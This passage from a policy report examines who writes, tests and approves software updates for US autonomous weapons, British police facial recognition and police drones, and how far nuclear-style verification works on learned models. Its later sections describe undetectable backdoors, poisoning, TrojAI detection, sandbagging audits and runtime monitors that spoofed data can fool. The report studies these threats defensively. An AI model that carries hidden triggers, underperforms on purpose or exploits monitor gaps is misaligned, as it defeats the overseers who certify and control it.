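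The rewrite is partly meant to give programmes more flexibility in development. The head of the weapons safety division told Segura that the best feedback comes from program offices, because they have to apply the rules. They are well placed to point out unclear requirements, such as those on the verifier's independence, but they would also benefit most from looser ones. Segura does not mention continuous delivery, so it is unclear whether the Air Force intends to change the ban.

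The new edition will at least have to update the ban's legal basis. The 2022 text bases the ban on the intent of an older Defense Department directive, but the surety policy that the Department of the Air Force signed in January 2026 implements the December 2024 instruction. The case for independent verification should still hold, because the newer instruction also covers unauthorised digital actions, and an automated pipeline that only the developer checks would be a poor defence against them.

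## Who can change the software of military and police AI today?

In the US armed forces, the service that owns an autonomous weapon is the first to judge whether a software change needs approval from senior officials. For police equipment, the manufacturer usually writes the update, and the law seldom requires anyone else to test it before officers use it. The main rules for both also don't require an independent search for sabotage, which an NSCCA provides for nuclear software.

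### When an autonomous weapon changes

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

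The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets an operator has selected.

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. The second group must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that trained operators can readily understand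 how to switch its functions on and off.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that the weapon falls outside the scope of the original approval. The Department of Defense does not define "substantially".

Suppose the three officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks tanks. An update that lets it attack trucks as well changes the set of targets, so the case for a new review is clear. Retraining its recognition software on better pictures of the same tanks changes the algorithm but not the mission. The drone may then mistake different things for tanks, but its owners could reasonably argue that the original approval still covers it.

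The service that owns the drone has to answer this question first, because it submits weapons for review. A working group of Pentagon officials advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or another part of the department asks. In nuclear certification, by contrast, the process owners do their own review of any change the program manager reports, so the office that wants the change approved makes fewer of the decisions.

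### What testers must repeat

Changes that do not need senior approval still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes must go through appropriate verification to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon test office outside the services, sets the standards for this verification. Testers should use automated tools whenever they can.

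The tests must look for new "operating states". An operating state is what the system is doing at a given moment, and a table called the state transition matrix lists which states can follow which. A drone's states might be searching, tracking an object, asking its operator for permission, attacking, and returning. If an update lets it go straight from tracking to attacking, the matrix has changed, and the Department of Defense may require new operational tests of the whole system. A new or revised state needs its own additional tests, as directed by the test office.

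This is a sensible way to catch changes in a program's structure, and it resembles the nuclear rule that software must allow only permitted changes of state. It is much less useful for the retrained tank-finder, which searches, tracks, asks and attacks in the same order as before. The matrix therefore stays the same even if the software now misidentifies a tractor as a tank. The general duty to test changes still applies, but whether the tests would find such an error depends on how well a learned model can be tested.

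The Department of Defense also wants autonomous weapons to be easy to change. Before fielding one, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour soon after discovery. A delay is dangerous when the weapon may attack the wrong people. But unless someone checks the changes, an insider could use the same ability to sabotage the weapon quickly.

The directive requires anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity to protect a weapon from interference by "unauthorized parties". That wording fits a hacker better than a programmer whose job is to change the code. The directive does not require a verifier to write tests hidden from the developer, or to rebuild the program and compare the result with the delivered copy.

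### Exemptions and waivers

Several kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- autonomous weapons that people supervise and that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects such as missiles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

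The testing rules still cover these weapons, and the department must record why each one is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber weapons at all.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how people intend to use them. Some weapons that could run fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A new setting or a small update might be enough to remove the operator from such a weapon's decisions. Without specific approval, commanders must not let anyone modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption. But if the capability is already in the code, an outsider would have difficulty seeing that someone had enabled it.

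Software that combines sensor data and proposes targets may run on a server far from any drone, and it is unclear whether it counts as a weapon system. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so under a narrow reading, an update that changed which buildings the software proposed as targets might never come before the three officials. CSIS argues that the department should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. Such updates would then come under review, but so would a great deal of ordinary military software.

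In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials, but testing is still required. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a legislative provision that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. These notices would help Congress see how often the department uses the exception, but only after each decision.

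### How the department speeds up releases

The directive determines which autonomous weapons need special approval. Other rules determine how quickly software moves, and most of them favour speed.

The software acquisition pathway, set out in Department of Defense Instruction 5000.87 (2020), lets the department buy software without the long milestone process designed for ships and aircraft. A programme that uses it should deliver its first working capability within a year of first committing development funds, and new capability at least once a year after that. The pathway has a separate track for software embedded in weapons. In March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made it the department's preferred route for software development. The duty to test autonomous weapons still applies, whatever route a programme takes.

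Software on military networks also needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official accepts the cybersecurity risk of running it. Under a continuous authorisation, which the department described in a February 2022 memorandum, a team can release new versions without applying each time. The team must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system against attacks, and build its software through an approved pipeline. The official approves the team and its methods more than any particular version. This can manage cyber risk well, but it provides little evidence about whether a new version chooses the right targets.

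The department has a much shorter target for AI models. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a main criterion for buying models. Most of these models will summarise documents or write code and won't be used in weapons. If one did become part of an autonomous weapon, the directive's testing rules would apply, and 30 days would leave little time for testing.

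Programmers increasingly use AI to write software updates. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, which took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as strictly as human-written code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software.

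These rules are useful, and the record would help investigators trace a fault to the model that produced it. However, the human approval rule, as reported, does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who asked for the code. Unless his team has a stricter rule, an insider could prompt a model to write a harmful change and then approve it himself.

The department has gone furthest in speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals if tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Lawyers should normally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.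 Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

The important rule for software is the one on safety reviews. Once a service has reviewed a weapon in a particular configuration and for a particular use, it may not do so again unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If "configuration" includes the software version, the ban would not cover an update, and a service could review it. If it does not, someone has to show that the update creates a new risk before examining it closely, which is hard. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

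The memorandum has a reasonable purpose, since a base under attack cannot wait months for a signature. But it makes refusing an update more work than approving one. A reviewer with vague doubts has to defend them in writing to people who have been told that delay is dangerous. Officials in the nuclear process, by contrast, can stop a change by not signing.

### What can the manufacturer change by itself?

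A military that rents its AI from a company also has to worry about changes the company makes without its approval. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

If agencies enforce this rule, manufacturers will lose an important part of their control over updates. A company could no longer replace a model overnight and tell its military customer afterwards. The memorandum does not specify which official must approve a change, or require that official to have it tested, so one contracting officer's signature might be enough. The rule also relies on the company to obey its contract. To stop a dishonest employee of the manufacturer from changing the software, the government would need technical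 control as well, such as a signing key without which the system rejects new software.

### Are there enough people to check?

The department may lack the staff to apply even its present rules. GAO surveyed ten officials who were building ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and published the results on 14 October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage this. Teams that do not know this are unlikely to notice when an update changes a system's behaviour. Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage.

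The division that teaches staff about these guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That office sets the standards for retesting autonomous weapons after a change, so the cut would weaken the most independent check the directive provides.

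A Senate committee wants to write the review process into law. Its draft, finished on 10 June, would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and create a database of failures and near misses. Investigators could use the targeting records to find out whether a weapon began to choose targets differently after a particular update. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. The Arms Control Association considered the Senate draft's prospects uncertain.

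The department is also reorganising how it develops autonomous systems. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that most buying will stay with the services for now, so the services would presumably keep control of most updates. The Senate draft proposes a similar command with its own authority for operational testing. That authority could speed up testing and bring it closer to real missions, but the command would then judge whether the new software it wanted worked.

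### A case: the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is the US Air Force's programme for jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The first prototypes were General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Other companies supplied the mission autonomy, the software that plans routes and tactics. In February 2026 the Air Force confirmed that Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, was providing this software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI was providing it for the YFQ-44A.

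The Air Force owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the specification for how the parts connect. It separates mission autonomy from the aircraft and from the flight software that keeps the aircraft stable. The Air Force can therefore replace one company's autonomy software with another's without redesigning the aircraft, and it does not depend on its manufacturer for every improvement.

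This separation resembles the partition that lets a nuclear bomber take frequent updates, but the slow-changing software on the bomber controls the weapon, while on the combat drone it keeps the aircraft in the air. The drone software that the Air Force wants to change quickly influences what the drone does in a fight. A faulty update to that software should not make the drone crash, but it could send the drone after the wrong aircraft. How strictly the Air Force separates the mission autonomy from the release of weapons is not public.

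The Air Force also has not published who approves each new software version. Its leaders have said that a human will decide whether one of these drones uses lethal force. If the drones have no mode intended for autonomous attack, they are semi-autonomous under the directive and do not need the three officials' approval. New versions would then go through the Air Force's own testing, and also through its airworthiness process if they could affect safe flight. If the Air Force later wanted the drones to choose their own targets, the change would need senior review, even if the aircraft stayed the same.

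### How often does combat drone software change?

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence, though most of it comes from interviews, not release records. Jamming is the main reason for frequent changes. When one side learns to block a drone's radio or satellite navigation, the other needs new frequencies, new software or a different way to navigate. Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, write in *Mass Precision Strike* (2024) that this cycle takes weeks, not years. Neither army publishes a log of its releases, so outsiders cannot tell software updates from changes to radios and other hardware, or know how many of the updates affect targeting.

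If twenty types of drone each received new software every six weeks, there would be more than 170 releases a year. Three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon could not examine that many changes seriously, so they would have to delegate the work or approve a range of changes in advance. A navigation update that counters a new kind of jamming also needs different checks from an update that changes what the drone attacks, and the directive leaves it largely to the services to tell the two apart.

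### A police system: facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts an officer if the score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, the police find more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Tony Mansfield reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). The live system was NeoFace V4, made by the Japanese company NEC, with a component called HD5 that finds faces in the picture. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras among members of the public.

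At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at this threshold. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others, and the difference was statistically significant.

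These figures apply to one version of the software at particular settings. If NEC trained a new model, the recognition rate and the false alerts for some group could both rise, and nobody could predict this from the 2023 results. No British statute specifically requires an independent test of each new version before police use it.

The closest thing to such a requirement comes from equality law. In August 2020, in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used an earlier system unlawfully. One reason was that the force had never properly checked, directly or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex. NEC had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty. The duty is continuing, so a force that installs a substantially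 different algorithm should check again. But the force can decide how to check, and because the duty concerns discrimination, it does not require anyone to look for a hidden function, such as code that never recognises one particular person.

One example of an actual change involves the facial recognition search in the UK's Police National Database, which compares a photograph with stored custody images after an event. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, for the Home Office, which published the findings in December 2025. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

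Police leaders had learned of the bias more than a year earlier. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that they raised the threshold in September 2024 to reduce the bias, then lowered it the following month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Changing the threshold required no new code, and the public did not vote on the change or hear about it at the time. The change altered the risk of a false match for everyone in the database.

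The Home Office meanwhile bought a replacement algorithm. The laboratory tested it and found settings at which it showed no significant bias, and the Home Office planned operational trials for early 2026. New algorithms should be independently tested before they enter service, but this test happened because the Home Office chose to commission it, and a less careful department could have skipped it.

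Federal agencies in the US have more written rules, but a single official may be able to set them aside. The Department of Homeland Security, whose officers make immigration arrests, forbids them to arrest or search someone based only on an AI system's output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported that the department now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, including the prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult others and document the reasons. The officer could use the same power to waive any rules in the policy for testing new software versions.

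### Police drones and robots

Manufacturers write the software for most police drones and robots. A police operator usually installs an update through the manufacturer's app or website, and drones kept in a docking station can receive updates over the internet. Police forces rarely have the source code, so an officer who approves an update can confirm that it came from the manufacturer but not what it does.

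A manufacturer can remove a safeguard from every drone it has sold by updating their software. In January 2025 the Chinese company DJI, whose drones many US police departments fly, stopped automatically blocking American users from flying into restricted zones such as airports. Pilots now get a warning they can dismiss. DJI announced the change and argued that the responsibility should lie with the pilot. A company, or an insider with access to its release system, could make other changes without announcing them.

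California's Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022, gives elected bodies some control over police equipment. A police department must get its city council or county board to approve a public policy on its "military equipment", which includes unmanned, remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles. The policy must describe each type of equipment, its capabilities and its permitted uses. The elected body reviews the policy every year, and the department needs new approval before using equipment for a purpose or in a manner that the body has not approved.

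This law would cover some updates. If a council had approved drones that an officer steers by hand, and an update let them follow a suspect through a city without a pilot, the department would arguably be using them in a new manner. The law would not cover a new version that did the same job with more errors, because it does not require the council to see or test the code. If an update removed the need for a remote pilot, a department might also claim that the machine no longer fell into the law's "remotely piloted" category, although a court could well reject that argument.

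In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police robots use deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after protests. The public had a chance to object because the law required the police department to put the policy to a vote. A software change delivered in a routine update might have gone unnoticed.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the update itself. The provider of a high-risk system, normally its manufacturer, must assess the system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count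 as substantial modifications.

Police facial recognition that identifies people at a distance is high risk under the Act. An unplanned change to the matching algorithm would probably need a new assessment if it changed the system's accuracy for some groups. A provider that had described regular retraining in its original documents might avoid one. The provider first judges whether a new assessment is needed, and may also be allowed to do the assessment itself if it follows the official technical standards, so the rule is a weak defence against a provider that wants to hide something. The Act does not make a drone or robot high risk merely because police use it, so an update to its navigation might fall outside the rule.

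As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high risk, including facial recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could update an autonomous weapon without any duty under it. The Act does not bind British police.

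The table shows who handles an update in each case.

| System | Who writes it | Who tests it | Who approves it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapon that needs senior review | Contractor or military service | The service, to standards set by the operational test office | Three senior officials if the change is substantial, otherwise the service | Not specified in the directive |
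| US weapon exempt from senior review | Contractor or military service | The service, to the same standards | The service, through its usual acquisition process | Not specified in the directive |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, mission autonomy | Collins Aerospace or Shield AI | Air Force and contractors | Official not public | Not public |
| Live facial recognition, London and South Wales | NEC | National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace V4; no statute requires a test of each later version | The police force; responsible official not clear from public records | Not public |
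| UK Police National Database face search | Cognitec wrote the version tested | National Physical Laboratory | Home Office chose the replacement; police leaders changed the threshold | Not public |
| Police drones and robots | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; results rarely public | Manufacturer releases it; in California, an elected body must approve a new use | Police operator, or manufacturer over the internet |

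## How much of this verification works on a learned model?

The nuclear checks that show which file is running work as well on a learned model as on ordinary code, but most of the checks that show what the file will do no longer work. A learned model's behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training, rather than from instructions that people write. A verifier can prove that a drone carries exactly the weights that testers examined, but nobody can yet read the weights and show that they contain no hidden behaviour.

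Most learned models are neural networks, which multiply their input by the weights and add up the results in many successive layers. A network that finds tanks in pictures may have millions of weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

### The nuclear rules, one by one

The Air Force manual counts data files as software, so a file of weights would need certification if it could affect a critical signal. The program that runs the network is ordinary code that a verifier could put through an NSCCA, which checks for sabotage as well as error, but the weights are harder to verify.

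| Rule for nuclear software | Does it work on a neural network? |
|---|---|
| Field only the certified version | Yes |
| Run only trusted programs | Yes, if the check at start-up covers the weights |
| No self-modification | Yes, if the developer freezes the weights |
| Reproducible builds | Sometimes, at a high cost |
| Trace every requirement | Only as far as the tests |
| Intelligible source code | No |
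| No unused code | The usual test tells the verifier nothing |
| Authorised functions "and nothing else" | No |

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. A computer can calculate the file's hash in minutes and compare it with the certified version's. But the model's answers also depend on the code that prepares each picture, the threshold for an alert, and any written instructions that a language model receives, so the certified configuration has to include these too. Engineers often round off the weights to fit a network onto a drone's small chip. The rounded network is a different file and may give different answers, so testers should examine that version. If a manufacturer runs the model on its own servers, the customer cannot calculate the hash and has to trust the manufacturer.

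Letting a network keep learning in service would defeat the purpose of the Department of the Air Force's ban on self-modification, because the network's behaviour in the field would no longer be the behaviour that was certified. If every drone in a squadron learned separately, there would soon be as many versions as drones. A developer might argue that the ban does not apply, because it covers changes to a program's instructions and learning changes only the network's weights. A developer can instead freeze the weights, collect data from missions, and train the next version at a base where testers can examine it.

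Reproducibility is harder. For a network, the equivalent of recompiling the program is to repeat the training and compare the weights. Training uses random numbers, which the developer can record, but the arithmetic may also vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1. Graphics chips may add thousands of numbers in a different order on each run, and the small differences grow as training continues.

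Developers can force a fixed order if they accept slower training and keep the same hardware and software. Repeating the whole training is affordable for a small network that recognises vehicles, but it could cost many millions of dollars for a large language model. A verifier might save money by repeating only some stretches of the training, but repeating 20 out of 1,000 would give it a 2% chance of checking the one that an insider had tampered with. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from the declared data, code and random numbers, and the data could still be malicious.

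Verifiers can trace safety rules to requirements and tests for both ordinary code and a neural network. With ordinary code, they can also read the lines that carry out each requirement. A network has no particular weights that carry out an instruction such as "do not attack ambulances", because whatever it has learned about ambulances is spread over many weights that also affect its other answers.

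This means updates take more work to check. The manual bases the amount of regression testing on which sections of a program changed. Retraining can change every weight slightly, so there may be no unchanged section, and testers have to treat the whole network as new.

The test for unused code, which looks for statements that never run, fails on a learned model. In an ordinary network, a single picture passes through every layer and uses nearly every weight. The test would therefore report complete coverage after one picture, even if the network had a hidden behaviour that the picture did not trigger.

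Another nuclear rule requires software to check messages from uncertified equipment for valid values, down to the bit level. This check would catch a temperature reading of a million degrees, but not a picture of a tank with a strange sticker on it, because every pixel would have a valid brightness.

The manual also prohibits open source and commercial software unless the developer has fully reviewed its source code. Many AI developers start from a model that another organisation has trained. The closest equivalent to source code for such a model is its training program and data, which the supplier may not release and which may be too large for anyone to read. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of these models.

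### Could a backdoor be impossible to find?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. A dishonest trainer can plant one in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and keep a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer by altering almost any input very slightly. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans, and the company can then sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

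The proof has two main results, and they apply to different situations:

- If the auditor can only ask the model questions, a trainer can put a backdoor into any model. The auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
- If the auditor also has the weights and the training data, the result holds only for particular training methods. One is called random Fourier features, and another produces a simple network with a single hidden layer.

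Both results assume that the auditor has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The second also requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training. If these assumptions hold, the second result rules out an efficient scanner that works for every kind of model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove it for the deep networks in today's drones and language models, so a scanner might still find every backdoor in those, but nobody has proved that one can.

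The first result matters most for police forces, which can often only submit pictures to the model and look at its answers. An army that owns the weights can at least check the file for signs of tampering.

The independent verifier could supply the random numbers before training starts, or several organisations could generate them together so that no single one controls the result. Either approach would fit well with nuclear practice. Having the developer reveal the numbers afterwards is not enough, because maliciously chosen numbers look like honest random ones. The developer would also have to prove that it carried out the training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that such proofs take much more computing than the training itself. The proofs also help only when the customer has already chosen the training method and hires someone to run it. A customer who relies on the developer's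 expertise could still receive a method designed to hide something.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, since some of the backdoors in the proof survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same training to learn which inputs are triggers. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments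 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

This is reassuring about outsiders who can corrupt only some of the data. It helps less against an insider who runs the training, because he may also control the random numbers or edit the weights directly, which Kaneko does not cover. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. After an attack, investigators may have some, but a verifier examining a new update usually has none.

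### What have auditors found in practice?

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, which began work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams wrote programs to detect backdoors, and government testers ran them on models that the teams had never seen. The teams could not obtain copies of the models or examine them by hand. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarised the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

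Two methods worked best. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models, especially when the auditor has similar clean models for comparison, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. The second works backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger. It needs more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the later rounds, which used larger models. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, and the programme did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights.

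False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit this weakness although nobody planted it. Such an alarm is still useful to a safety certifier because the weakness is real, but it is a false lead for an investigator trying to identify a saboteur.

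The detectors were also less reliable on backdoors that worked only some of the time, which could still be useful to an attacker who expects hundreds of opportunities. Four teams had detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from those with strong backdoors. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In another round, with models that answered questions about a text, the typical decline was small. Twelve models are too few to establish a general rate, but the result suggests that a detector should not be certified only on obvious cases.

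A scan of a model's weights can detect backdoors very well under favourable conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that flagged every backdoor tested in several small language models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used a different learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. After a correction, the scan no longer flagged those two and still caught all 50 models with backdoors in that test. But for one family of models, the alarm threshold depended on a single clean example. Updates often involve new training settings, so a verifier using this scan would need clean models trained in the same way.

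Other experiments have used people or AI agents as auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2025) describes an experiment on detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. The auditors had access to the models' internal workings and a combined 160 hours to work.

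The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5. The first team had given the honest models odd habits to confuse the auditors, so the false alarm rate in ordinary work would probably be lower. One team and five models are too few to estimate that rate.

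*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an automated auditor to test more models, 56 in total. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the models, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts.

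Tools that inspected the models' internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. On the hardest group of models, the auditor had a lower success rate with nine of the 12 tools than by chatting alone, often because it followed misleading clues. The auditor was a small AI model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. However, the auditor was allowed ten guesses per run, which is generous. Every model also had something to find, so the experiment does not measure how often the auditor would report a problem in a model that had none.

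People have sometimes done better. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data. Governments therefore have good reason to demand both from their suppliers, although access was not enough for the British auditors.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with a much better detector. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a scan catches 95% of backdoors but flags 5% of clean updates. Scanning 1,000 updates would produce about 51 alarms, and only about one would be real. Officials who had to delay an update after every alarm might soon start ignoring the alarms.

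### Can a simple monitor keep the model in check?

Because nobody can fully verify the network, engineers can put a simpler program, called a runtime monitor, between it and the machine. The monitor checks each action the network proposes against fixed limits. If an action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a conventional backup program. The monitor can be short and easy to understand, so an independent verifier could examine it with the full nuclear verification method. Engineers could then update the network often without changing the monitor.

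F-16 fighters have carried a similar system since 2014, although it overrides human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control only when a crash is imminent. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. This is strong evidence that an automatic override can work in flight without constantly interfering.

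Flight tests of learned software have used similar protection. In April 2024 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced that learned software had flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified for Air Force experiments, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 the previous September. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned software, and the aircraft's own systems could disengage it if it exceeded set limits.

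The pilots did not need to use the switch in the dogfights, and nobody was trying to sabotage the software. The tests therefore show that engineers can revise a learned pilot quickly inside a protective system, but they provide little evidence of how well the protection would work in an emergency or against sabotage.

A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can stop a drone from leaving an approved area, flying too low, or firing without an operator's consent. Checking whether an object in a camera image is a tank or a tractor is harder, because the monitor would need its own way to recognise vehicles, which would probably be another learned model with the same weaknesses. A monitor can also receive false data. If an enemy faked the satellite navigation signal, the monitor might not detect that the drone had left its area.

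Choosing a safe response is also harder than in a nuclear system. A nuclear weapon is normally safe when it does nothing, but an aircraft that does nothing will crash. A police robot that freezes in a doorway might block people trying to escape. Designers have to choose a fallback for each situation, and the verifier has to check those choices as carefully as the limits.

Some monitors look inside the network for unusual activity. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested one on language models with backdoors. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of attempts to use a backdoor the first time they occurred, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It could be a useful extra layer because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But if a system processed 10,000 inputs a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms a day. The method also relies on statistics about normal use, so it cannot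 give the same kind of assurance as a fixed altitude limit.

### What can mathematical proof cover?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a property for every input in a defined range. It is the closest substitute for the nuclear requirement that software do nothing unauthorised, because it does not depend on the tester choosing the right input.

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University demonstrated this kind of verification on neural networks in 2017. They examined an experimental collision avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is above zero. One property they checked, and proved for most of the networks, was that the system would never advise "no conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

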